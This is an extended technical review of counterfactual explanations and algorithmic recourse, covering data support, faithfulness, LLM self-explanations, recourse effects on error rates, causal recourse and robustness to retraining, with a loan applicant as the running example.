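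Gemou and colleagues divide the search's outcomes into three groups. Supported and unsupported flips both change the prediction, but a supported flip ends near enough to known examples of the target class, while an unsupported flip ends where such examples are scarce. In the third group, the prediction does not change. They do not give a numerical value for "near enough", and a stricter cut-off would turn some supported flips into unsupported ones.

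The rate of supported flips closely followed the overall flip rate. The paper concludes that a counterfactual must reach a supported region, not just cross the boundary. But the same pattern would appear if unsupported flips were rare, in which case a check for support would have rejected few of the counterfactuals in these experiments. The check would matter more for data in which many flips end far from any known example.

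They also show that a search can take support into account. On an image of an 8, the standard search failed to reach the class 3 and ended at a distance of 11.3 from known 3s. A second version, which penalized distance from known 3s, changed the prediction and ended at 6.1. But this version also used a different step size and search radius, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

### From embeddings to loan applications

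An applicant needs to know what balance to aim for, and she cannot read that from a point in embedding space. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a flip there does not guarantee a plausible or feasible change to the input. For illustration, they retrieve the training example nearest to where the search ends, which shows what the target region looks like but is not a counterfactual. They also warn that their findings may not carry over to nonlinear models that learn the embedding and the boundary together, or to other search procedures. None of their data sets is a table of personal features like those in a loan application, and they did not test whether anyone benefits from a supported flip.

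They also list the limits of their measure of support, which depends on the number of examples, the balance between classes and how embeddings spread out in different directions. A rare class will tend to look poorly supported simply because it has fewer examples.

Distance is also a weak guide to density when there are many dimensions. If data are spread evenly around a point and nine in ten examples are removed, the distance to the twentieth neighbour grows by a factor of about 3.2 in two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, it grows by 0.3%. Real embeddings usually vary in far fewer directions than that, so the effect is weaker, but a small difference in distance can still mean a large difference in the amount of data.

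### Does weak support mean a wrong prediction?

If thin data makes counterfactuals unreliable, predictions should be wrong more often where data is sparse. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea on ordinary inputs in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. They discarded the most isolated examples of each class, then calculated a "trust score" by dividing a new input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. A high score means that the input is much closer to known examples of the predicted class than to those of any other. The score identified correct predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence when the data had few or moderately many dimensions, but the results were less clear in high dimensions.

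Those results do not isolate the effect of thin data, because the trust score partly measures closeness to a boundary. An input halfway between two classes gets a score of 1 whether the nearest examples are close by or far away.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) separates the two signals more cleanly, in an image classifier with ten classes. The signals were an image's distance from the centre of its predicted class and the classifier's confidence, which is low near a boundary. Misclassified images were further from the centre on average, but low confidence was a better sign of error. In random pairs of one misclassified and one correctly classified image, the misclassified image was further from the centre of its predicted class 82% of the time and had lower confidence 92% of the time. Adding distance to a combination of confidence and entropy made error detection worse.

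This is evidence against judging predictions by support alone, at least for ordinary images, but it comes from one run. Distance to the centre of a class is also a cruder measure than distance to the nearest examples, since a class can have dense regions away from its centre. Counterfactuals may behave differently from ordinary images, because a search can reach regions where real inputs never occur. Confidence is a poor guide in those regions. For example, a digit classifier labelled a shirt an eight with 99% confidence.

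Strong support does not guarantee a good outcome either. Jiang and colleagues prove that a classifier probably agrees with the best possible one when its trust score is high, but even the best possible one makes many mistakes where classes overlap. If thousands of past borrowers resembled the applicant with $14,000 and half of them defaulted, her counterfactual would still have excellent support under the measure used by Gemou and colleagues, because it counts only the borrowers who repaid.

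## The case for staying close to the boundary

The case for staying close to the boundary is strongest when the purpose of a counterfactual is to explain. The objections so far mostly judge a counterfactual by what happens to someone who follows it, but an applicant, an auditor or a developer may only want to know how the model decides. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) distinguish between using counterfactuals to explain a person's prediction, by showing the model's local decision boundary, and using them to recommend what the person should change. They study only recommendations, and their results count against using the closest counterfactual for that purpose.

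### What the closest counterfactual rules out

Suppose the bank had told the applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of $40,000. That may be true, and it is plausible if many approved customers have about that much. But she would learn only that the decision changes somewhere between $4,000 and $40,000, whereas from the $14,000 figure she learns where it changes.

If the search is exact, she also learns from the closest counterfactual that no smaller change would get her the loan. In the earlier example, $5,000 of savings or $10,000 of income counted as one unit, so the extra $10,000 in her account is a change of 2 units. She can work out that saving another $5,000 and getting a $9,000 raise, a total change of 1.9 units, would not be enough. She can't draw that conclusion from the counterfactual at $40,000, or from one found by a search that got stuck in a poor local solution.

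The closest counterfactual still doesn't reveal the whole rule, so more distant ones can be a useful addition. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that checks whether a text has at least ten words. The closest counterfactual to a three-word text has ten words, and examples with even more words help a reader see that the classifier depends on length.

### A strange boundary is a fact about the model

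Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a simple network that classifies over 90% of handwritten digits correctly. They used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7, and the network assigned all three results a high probability of being a 7. The method that only minimises distance produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another produced what looked like an adversarial example. Only REVISE, which uses a separate generative model of real digits, produced an image that looked much like a 7.

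Someone who saw only the REVISE image might conclude that the network responds to the shape of a 7, because the generative model made the image realistic. In fact, an almost invisible change is enough to change the network's prediction. Similarly, a bank's random forest might approve the applicant at $14,000 but refuse her at $15,000. A method that looks only where there are many past customers could suggest $20,000, and nobody would find the fault.

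Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should be faithful first and plausible second. To measure faithfulness, they start from random inputs and move them, with some noise, towards higher scores for the target class. This produces examples of what the model has learned about the class. A counterfactual is faithful if it is close to these generated examples, and plausible if it is close to real ones. The table gives average distances on Californian housing data for two sets of neural networks. Their own method, ECCCo, penalises points that are atypical for the model or that it classifies with high uncertainty.

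| Networks | Method | Distance from generated examples | Distance from real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Distance only | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | Distance only | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to model the inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

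For the ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals were the least plausible. This conflict largely disappeared in networks that had also learned what realistic inputs look like. This suggests improving the model instead of filtering its explanations, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes a way to train models to have plausible explanations.

In the table, however, the closest counterfactuals were the least faithful in both sets of networks, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that closeness tends to go with lower faithfulness. Typical members of the target class score well on their measure, and these usually lie well past the boundary. The measure shows what the model has learned about approved applicants, whereas the closest counterfactual shows where approval begins.

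### What an auditor can learn from impossible advice

A common example of an implausible counterfactual is that an applicant would get the loan if she were younger. Many methods exclude such changes because nobody can make them. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) point out that this counterfactual can be informative for someone checking the model for bias. They advise data scientists to consider everyone with an interest in the explanation before deciding what is plausible. Even the applicant might benefit, since the explanation could prompt her to ask whether the system is fair.

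In the law school example from Wachter and colleagues, a rule against changing race would have produced more useful advice but hidden the network's dependence on race. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) cites a finding by Lakkaraju and Bastani that explanations that avoid sensitive features such as gender and race can mislead people into trusting a model more. That finding concerned explanations of the actual prediction, not counterfactuals.

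*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that filters based on data density could also give people from minorities worse explanations if a model uses ethnicity, because the data may be densest around the majority group. Those may be the people whose treatment an auditor most wants to examine.

This is mainly an argument against filtering, and closeness alone does not guarantee that a bias will show up. Suppose that being ten years younger would raise the applicant's score by 0.2, as much as the extra $10,000 in savings. If ten years counts as one unit of distance, the closest counterfactual changes her age. If four years counts as one unit, the same change in age counts as 2.5 units and the closest counterfactual changes her savings instead, even though the model treats age the same way. An auditor should therefore keep the other features fixed and search over age alone. The point where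 the decision changes then shows how much age matters.

### Language models and their own boundaries

Closeness has also become an issue for large language models, which can be asked to explain their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three tasks:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education;
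- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

For each task, the team listed all combinations of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and collected each model's prediction for every one. This gave them the complete decision boundary, so they could look up the true closest counterfactual for any input. They then asked each model to revise each input so that its answer would change. In separate conversations, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they measured distance.

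The measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For houses, an extra bedroom counts as 0.0625 and another 1,000 square feet as about 0.026. The excess distance is how much further the model's counterfactual lies from the input than the closest one does. Mayne and colleagues calculate it only for valid counterfactuals. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

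| Task | Valid, open request | Excess distance | Valid, minimal request | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the open request, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, but many went far past the boundary. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tasks. When it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is valid for every house that o3 prices below the threshold, so it gives no information about the particular house or which feature made the difference.

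Edits that are too small do more harm, because they give a false account of the model. Mayne and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient has a systolic blood pressure of 135 and a prediction of high risk. According to the model's explanation, it would have predicted low risk at 110. If it would still have predicted high risk, the doctor has a wrong idea of how the model works, and the patient may aim for a target that would not change the prediction. With the minimal request, about four in five answers on house prices gave edits that were too small to change the prediction.

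The small excess distances in the last column are also weak evidence that the models are good at finding close counterfactuals, because the measure excludes all failed edits, and very small edits are valid mainly when the input was already near the boundary. The models found an exact closest counterfactual only 15% of the time with the minimal request and 3% with the open one.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. An unstable boundary explains little. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Arithmetic is not the main obstacle either, since the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time but still did badly on the main task. In 30 samples of written reasoning from one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the team found no attempt by the model to predict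 its own answer. Instructing it to do so raised the validity of its house-price counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and performance on this task, so it is hard to predict how current models would do.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report better results, though also with older models. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts that did or did not imply a given statement. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own prediction 4% of the time, and the largest model's edits did so 89% of the time. Across all settings, this rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each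 doubling in model size.

This does not overturn the earlier result. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close an edit is to the original text, because nobody can list every possible text to find the closest counterfactual. In one example, the edit changes a review from calling a film dull and predictable to calling it engaging and enjoyable. A smaller edit might have been enough to change the classification, so the large models may be going well past the boundary.

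The new study also gives only weak evidence that closeness conflicts with validity. One prompt, which had the model first list the words behind its prediction, produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it made the explanations less faithful, meaning that fewer edits changed the prediction. But averaged over all settings, its edits changed 63% of predictions, compared with 62% for the basic prompt and 65% for one that kept the earlier conversation.

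Other kinds of self-explanation may be more reliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations help predict their answers to related cases taken from real data. For counterfactuals, it is safer to search by querying the model, as Mayne and colleagues did to find the true closest ones, since this can find points that are both valid and close.

### Counterfactuals as training examples

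If points near a boundary are informative about a model, they should help build a copy of it. Knowledge distillation builds such a copy by training a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tried this with very few examples, half of them counterfactuals.

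They give two theoretical reasons why this should work. For logistic regression, the information that an example provides about the teacher's parameters is proportional to

p · (1 − p)

where p is the teacher's predicted probability. This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a boundary example counts roughly five times as much as an otherwise similar one that the teacher classifies with confidence.

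The other reason also covers curved boundaries. An original and its counterfactual lie on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary. If the student agrees with the teacher on both, its boundary must also cross the line between them. Suppose that no pair is more than α apart and that every point on either boundary is within ε of such a crossing. Then the two boundaries are never more than α + ε apart, so the limit is tighter when the points in each pair are closer together. But the condition on ε is strict, because it rules out any stretch of the student's boundary far from the training pairs.

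In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the counterfactuals, and the team checked that these changed the teacher's prediction. With eight examples of Amazon reviews, standard distillation reached an accuracy of 67.1%. Replacing half of the examples with counterfactuals to the other half raised accuracy to 75.8%. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 83.5%. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and with 512 film reviews, using counterfactuals was slightly less accurate than standard distillation, at 91.3% against 91.7%.

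The gain shrank when the student received only class labels, so much of it depended on the teacher's probabilities. This makes sense near a boundary, where a label doesn't show how close the decision was. But closeness itself may not have caused the gain, because the experiments compare counterfactuals with ordinary examples, not close counterfactuals with distant ones, and GPT-4o's edits were not necessarily the smallest possible.

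Kehelella and Dutta (2026) give a stronger reason for doubt. In *COFFEQA*, they distilled models that answer questions about a passage. They sorted ordinary examples by the teacher's margin, which is the gap between its two most likely words, averaged over the answer. Students trained on 100 examples from the group with the smallest margins scored 66 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, while those trained on examples with larger margins scored 72 to 73. By the formula for logistic regression, the small-margin examples should have been the most useful. Perhaps they were also the hardest questions, or the ones the teacher most often got wrong.

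Kehelella and Dutta then paired small-margin examples with counterfactuals, which they made by changing the passage so that it supported a different answer. For one family of models, this raised the average score from 66.4 to 69.3. But the students in the comparison group had trained only on small-margin examples, which had already proved harmful. The counterfactuals clearly made those examples more useful, though choosing examples with larger margins might have helped as much or more.

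### When someone acts on the advice

A student model that copies its teacher's boundary perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. That is acceptable if the aim is to reproduce or inspect the teacher, but an applicant who spends two years saving wants a target that will serve her well. Because of selection bias, the exact nearest crossing tends to be too low a target. Christodoulou and Sun warn that when a classifier is wrong, advice that merely crosses its boundary can compound the error.

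The smallest change may not take the least effort in the end. If the bank adopts a new model while the applicant is saving, she may have to do more to be approved. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this extra effort the "cost of negative surprise". In their experiments, advice that stayed in regions with data required larger changes at first but depended less on which model the bank used. They conclude that recommendations should not always be for the smallest possible change.

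People may not want the smallest change either. In an exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), participants preferred distant counterfactuals because they thought these offered a more detailed plan of action. But the plan people prefer may not be a good one. The paper gives the example of advice to take a better-paid job when the lower-paid one has better health insurance.

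The bank could recommend that the applicant save $16,000 while telling her that its model would approve her at $14,000. It can verify the $14,000 figure by running the model, but to justify recommending $16,000 it needs evidence about whether people who raise their balance become more likely to repay.

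## Whether the real outcome changes along with the prediction

The bank trained its model on people who already had their balances when they applied, not on people who raised them to get a loan. Suppose half of past borrowers with the applicant's age and income and a $14,000 balance repaid. If she saves up to $14,000, the money may protect her against a bad month, and she may be as likely to repay as they were. But their balances may mostly have been a sign of steady habits. If she borrows $10,000 from a relative for a week, she'll reach the same balance without having those habits, and she may be no more likely to repay than before.

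To compare these possibilities, Fokkema and colleagues look at a classifier's risk, or average loss, with and without recourse. Without recourse, the classifier judges people on their original features X₀, and they later have an outcome Y. With recourse, some of the people the classifier would refuse change their features to X before the decision, and their outcomes may change too. If each wrong decision counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the risk is the error rate, which is the share of decisions where the bank approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid.

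The framework has two extreme cases:

- **Compliant:** the person's chance of a good outcome becomes that of people who already had the new features, P(Y | X).
- **Defiant:** the chance stays as it was, P(Y | X₀), even though the features have changed.

For the applicant, suppose that the model is perfect, so her present score of 0.3 is her true chance of repaying.

| Situation | Chance of repaying | Decision | Chance that the decision is wrong |
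|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of $4,000 | 0.3 | Refuse | 0.3 |
| Balance of $14,000, compliant | 0.5 | Approve | 0.5 |
| Balance of $14,000, defiant | 0.3 | Approve | 0.7 |

A defiant response need not be dishonest, since people can follow advice in good faith without changing the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts from their symptoms and other facts that they don't have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the prediction but is just as infectious. *CERBO* (2026), which presents a way to train models so that a chosen share of refused people have affordable recourse, also warns that an action can change the decision without changing the outcome.

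Compliance is certain only in special cases. For instance, editing a molecule's structure also changes its real properties, which is why Teufel and colleagues could check their counterfactuals against true values. For classification, they would call a counterfactual truthful if the classifier changes its label and the new label is correct. They note that checking this requires a source of correct labels for inputs that are in no data set, and that few tasks have one. When counterfactuals concern people, researchers often assume compliance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions change the data they are about, describes recourse as meant to preserve the relationship between features and outcomes.

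### More errors, even when everyone improves

Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse raises the error rate of the best possible classifier in both cases.

1. People whom the classifier approves keep their features, and so do refused people who don't act. Their error rates stay the same.
2. Take a refused person who acts, and let p be her true chance of a good outcome. The best classifier refuses her only if p is below one half. Before she acts, the refusal is wrong with probability p.
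3. The cheapest counterfactual lies on the boundary, where the true chance is one half. Because she complies, this becomes her own chance. The classifier now approves her, and the approval is wrong with probability one half.
4. Her chance of a wrong decision has therefore risen by ½ − p, which is positive. Adding this up over everyone who acts gives the total increase in the error rate.

The result holds for any cost that rises on the way to the counterfactual, and the increase is above zero if a measurable share of refused people act. In the defiant case, the chance of a wrong decision rises from p to 1 − p. This increase of 1 − 2p is exactly twice the increase in the non-defiant case.

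An example from the same paper has two equally common classes and two features. The features are normally distributed around (1, 1) in the favourable class and (−1, −1) in the other. In both classes, each feature has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.5. The best classifier approves everyone whose features add up to zero or more. In the favourable class, the sum has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the classifier wrongly rejects a member of this class with probability Φ(−2/√3), or about 0.124. By symmetry, the error rate is the same in the other class.

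Suppose every refused person moves to the nearest point on the boundary. In the compliant case, the half of the population that moved has an error rate of 0.5 and the half that was already approved still has a rate of 0.124, so the overall error rate is 0.31. In the defiant case, the overall error rate is 0.5, because the classifier approves everyone and half of them belong in the unfavourable class.

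But real outcomes improve in the compliant case, where the share of people with a favourable outcome rises from 50% to 69%. The improvement is not specific to this example, because ½ − p in step 4 is also the increase in the person's chance of a good outcome. The error rate rises because refusing someone with poor prospects counted as a correct decision, while approving the same person once their odds are even is wrong half the time.

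Whether that is harmful depends on who bears the losses. A threshold of one half suits a bank that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. On average, this bank breaks even on loans at the boundary, just as it does when it refuses them, so compliant recourse leaves its expected profit unchanged. However, if the example described loans, the share ending in default would rise from 12% to 31%. The applicant has to weigh an even chance of default against not getting the loan. Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever the risk rises, though they suggest extending the framework to lenders and users with different losses.

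The defiant case is worse for both sides. She would default with probability 0.7, and the bank would lose money on average.

### Imperfect classifiers and simulated outcomes

Real classifiers are not optimal, so a second theorem covers classifiers whose scores change continuously. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is within ε of one half everywhere on the classifier's boundary. In the compliant case, the error rate cannot fall if at least a share ½ + ε of the refused people who act were correctly refused. With ε = 0.1, that share is 60%. The condition can fail because too many of these refusals were wrong or because the true chance on the boundary is far from one half. In the defiant case, the error rate rises whenever more than half of these refusals were correct, wherever the boundary lies.

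Another of their theorems covers losses that depend on the score, such as the log loss used to train many classifiers. A score of one half gives a log loss of about 0.69 whatever the outcome, so the result is the same for compliant and defiant people. A bank that monitored only this loss could not tell whether its advice had helped anyone.

In experiments with artificial data, the error rate rose for all ten classifiers on two of three data sets. The third consisted of two rings, one inside the other, with the favourable class on the inner ring. Logistic regression's error rate fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on this set. Its straight boundary cuts through both rings, so many people from the outer ring moved to points inside the inner one, where a good outcome was likely.

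For real data, Fokkema and colleagues had to simulate people's outcomes after they moved to a counterfactual. On census data, where the favourable outcome is a high income, they used 30,000 people to train a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, and another 10,000 to calibrate its probabilities. They trained the classifiers on 5,000 other people. After moving a refused person to a counterfactual, they drew a new outcome using the calibrated model's probability at that point. The results therefore assume compliance and depend on the calibrated model being accurate at the counterfactuals.

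The table shows error rates on the census data with the method of Wachter and colleagues. The last column follows from the one before it. If the search succeeds for every refused person, the classifier then approves everyone, so its only errors are approvals of people with the unfavourable outcome. Before recourse, 24% of people had a high income.

| Classifier | Error before | Error after | Share with a high income after |
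|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.27 | 73% |
| Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Boosted trees | 0.15 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.18 | 0.76 | 24% |

The rise for the small neural network is uncertain (±0.11 over ten runs). For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the simulated people were no better off after moving to their counterfactuals, even though the simulation made them compliant. Those counterfactuals must have been in places where the calibrated model gave a low probability of high income. Applicants face this risk when a classifier's boundary is badly placed.

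Boosted trees are the clearest exception to the predicted rise. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that exceptions may occur when a classifier is hardly better than guessing about the people it refuses, but here at least 83% of the refusals must have been right, given an error rate of 15% and 76% of people in the unfavourable class. A better explanation is that the counterfactuals landed far from even odds, at points where the calibrated model gave a high income a probability of about 0.95 or more on average. Tree scores move in jumps, so crossing one split can take someone from well below the threshold to well above it, and the theorem does not cover such scores. The calibrated model was itself made of boosted trees and may have had some of the same splits.

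Boosted trees did not show this advantage with two other search methods. Their error rate rose from 0.15 to 0.17 with one and from 0.16 to 0.35 with the other, though the margins of error were wide.

On a data set of home equity loans, most error rates rose, and the gain in real outcomes was often small. The small neural network's error rate rose from 0.27 to 0.46, so about 54% of people had the favourable outcome after recourse, compared with 48% before. On a third data set, of consumer credit, the error rate seemed to fall for several classifiers. Only 7% of people in it belonged to the unfavourable class, and some classifiers made more errors than a rule that approves everyone. Many of the classifiers' refusals were mistakes, and recourse corrected them. The estimates varied too much to confirm the fall.

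### Going further past the boundary

Newer methods don't stop at the boundary, and the theorem's reasoning also shows how far past it they would have to go to reduce errors. If someone who follows the advice reaches a point with a true chance q of a good outcome, approving them is wrong with probability 1 − q. The error rate falls only if this is less than p, the chance that rejecting them was wrong, so q must exceed 1 − p. For the applicant, whose chance was 0.3, q must be above 0.7. At the 2 percentage points per $1,000 assumed earlier, that requires a balance of more than $24,000. Someone with a chance of 0.1 would have to reach more than 0.9. A bank that cares only about profit can accept a lower q, since any q above one half makes the loan worthwhile on average.

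Fokkema and colleagues reply that methods for finding realistic counterfactuals are not designed to achieve a high q. They account for how common a combination of features is, but not for how often people with those features repay. If such a method avoids raising the error rate, it does so "by luck, but not by design". Moving further past the decision boundary also doesn't help defiant people, whose chance of repaying stays the same however their features change.

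The reply is good against methods that consider only density, but it doesn't apply to a method that requires a high chance of a good outcome and estimates that chance well.

A lender can also move people past the true boundary without changing the search. Suppose that applicants are willing to save up to $10,000 more and that the lender raises its requirement from $14,000 to $24,000. Applicants who already have at least $14,000 save until they qualify, so the lender approves the same people as it would have without recourse. If they comply, their chance of repaying rises to at least 0.7, and the error rate falls. If they are defiant, the error rate is the same as it would have been without recourse, and they have saved the extra money for nothing. Fokkema and colleagues prove both results for sets of classifiers in which the lender can always offset recourse by shifting the boundary in this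 way.

### Recommending only what changes the outcome

Following the advice changes the real outcome only if the advice concerns causes of that outcome. An ordinary counterfactual treats every feature the model uses as a way to change the decision, including features that only reflect the outcome, as a cough reflects an infection. Causal recourse, an older alternative, accounts for how features affect one another, such as higher income leading to more savings. But it still looks for the action that changes the prediction with the least effort.

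König and colleagues replace this goal with improvement. Their method solves

minimise cost(a) over all actions a with P(Y = 1 after a | x) ≥ γ

where x is the person's present features and γ is the required chance of a good outcome. Estimating this chance takes a causal model, which describes how an action affects both the other features and the outcome. If every action costs something, the solution changes only causes of the outcome, because paying to change anything else would achieve nothing.

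The person also needs the classifier to recognise the improvement. Suppose that its scores after the action equal the true chance on average, so the average score is at least γ. With a threshold of t, people it refuses have scores of at most t, and people it approves have scores of at most 1. If η is the share it approves, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η) · t, and therefore

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5 and a γ of 0.95, at least 90% of those who act on the advice get approval. With a γ of 0.5, the guarantee drops to zero. Changing a real cause makes people more likely to comply, but the choice of γ takes them past the boundary. A bank that used causal advice with a γ of 0.5 would still approve people at even odds.

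König and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated worlds where they knew the true effect of every action. In one, a model predicted programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost nobody who followed them became skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience, which worked but took more effort. In another world, where every feature was a cause, causal recourse led to improvement only about half the time, as expected from the argument about the boundary with a threshold of 0.5.

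These tests assumed correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have. The individualised version of the method needs a full causal model. A less precise version needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, but assumes that no hidden factor affects several of them. König and colleagues recognise that improvement-focused advice isn't enough for someone who wants to contest a decision.

### When many people follow the advice

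Even advice to change a real cause can fail. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses degrees and GitHub activity to judge whether people are qualified. Whether they are actually qualified depends on having a degree and on a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified.

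Among people with a degree, 55% are qualified, so the company accepts them all. It refuses those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55, and advises them to get a degree. Once they have one, they look like the people it has always accepted, but only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%. The degree helped, since none of them were qualified before, but it didn't raise the share to 55%. Their response lies between compliant and defiant because the refusal had selected people with low autonomy. The same could happen to a bank if people with low balances tend to have other problems that it doesn't record.

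The company then retrains its model. If people who followed the advice make up 20% of the new data, only 43% of those with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. The new model rejects them all, including those who had a degree from the start.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the model has learned from people who followed it. They show that, when there are no hidden common causes, advice can lose this validity for only two reasons. Either the advice changes a feature that is an effect of the outcome, or, as with the degree, such a feature influenced the decision or the choice of advice. The second problem disappears if the hidden factors are redrawn at random between applications, or if causes and hidden factors combine in a simple way, such as by addition.

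In one experiment, researchers modelled college admissions on real data, with first-year grades as the outcome, and retrained the classifier on data that included people who had followed its advice. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, and did not change for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. But the researchers had assumed that the effects of the outcome were easier to change than its causes, so the experiment shows what happens when gaming the classifier is the easiest option, but not how often that is the case. They advise lenders to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualifications, and to avoid relying on standard counterfactuals.

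*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the advice. The recommended action still maximises the predicted score minus the cost of acting. But the lender predicts how people's features and real outcomes will respond, refits the model to the result, and repeats this until the model stops changing. If people raise a feature that has no effect on repayment, the refitted model should rely on it less. In simulations with two credit data sets, models trained this way had lower losses than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

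The method assumes that the causal relationships are known. Refitting is guaranteed to converge only when responses are far weaker than those in the simulations. One of the data sets describes 30,000 real credit card clients in Taiwan, but the researchers generated the outcomes from a logistic regression model. The results therefore can't show whether real clients who followed the advice would have been more likely to pay their bills.

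To find that out, a lender would have to follow people over time. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats recourse as two decisions about the same person, with some hidden circumstances changing in between and others staying the same. It develops ways to estimate the effects of advice using "recourse data", which record the same people before and after they act. The bank could compare repayment by customers who raised their balance to $14,000 after a refusal with repayment by customers who had $14,000 when they first applied. If the first group did worse, the compliant assumption would be too optimistic. But equal repayment would not prove that saving helped, because people who manage to save $10,000 may already have been more likely to repay.

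## Whether a counterfactual survives retraining and noisier data

The applicant needs two years to save $10,000, and by then the bank will probably have a new model. The bank may retrain on newer loans, correct a few records or repeat the training with different random starting values. Any of these can move the decision boundary, even if nobody has followed the bank's advice.

Researchers usually call a counterfactual robust if it is still valid under the new model, which here means that the model approves her at $14,000. Whether the new model would produce a similar counterfactual for her original application is a separate question, better called stability. If the boundary moves to $14,100, the target hardly changes, but the bank refuses her at $14,000. If it moves to $9,000, she still gets her loan, even though the new advice is very different. Robustness matters most to someone who is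 already saving, while stability matters more to an auditor, who learns little about the data from an explanation that changes whenever the bank repeats the training.

### Old advice, new model

A closest counterfactual has no margin, so any movement of the boundary away from the applicant makes it invalid. If retraining moved the boundary towards her as often as away from her, old advice would stay valid half the time. Selection bias should lower that share, because the old search picked the direction in which the old model's errors brought the boundary closest, and the new model makes different errors. In the earlier illustration with five equal distances and independent errors, the new model approves the old point only if its estimate for that direction is below all five old estimates. Each of the six estimates is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 6.

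In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues ran an early test on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. They generated counterfactuals with one model and checked them against other models with similar error rates. Their plots show that on Give Me Some Credit, about 70% to 100% of the counterfactuals from one linear model stayed valid under another. On HELOC, less than about 15% of a linear model's counterfactuals stayed valid under random forests.

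They also derived a limit on how much people must change, on average, to satisfy two models at once. The limit depends on how differently the models score the people they refuse, not directly on the models' overall error rates. Advice based on one model may therefore fail under another that is equally accurate.

Much smaller changes to a model can invalidate advice. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, using neural networks on six data sets. For each data set, they trained a network and generated counterfactuals, then trained 100 more networks with new random seeds and another 100 with one random training example removed. With a method that minimises straight-line distance, between 36% and 73% of the counterfactuals stayed valid when one example was removed, depending on the data set. With a new seed, between 23% and 70% stayed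 valid, and the rate was below half on four of the six data sets.

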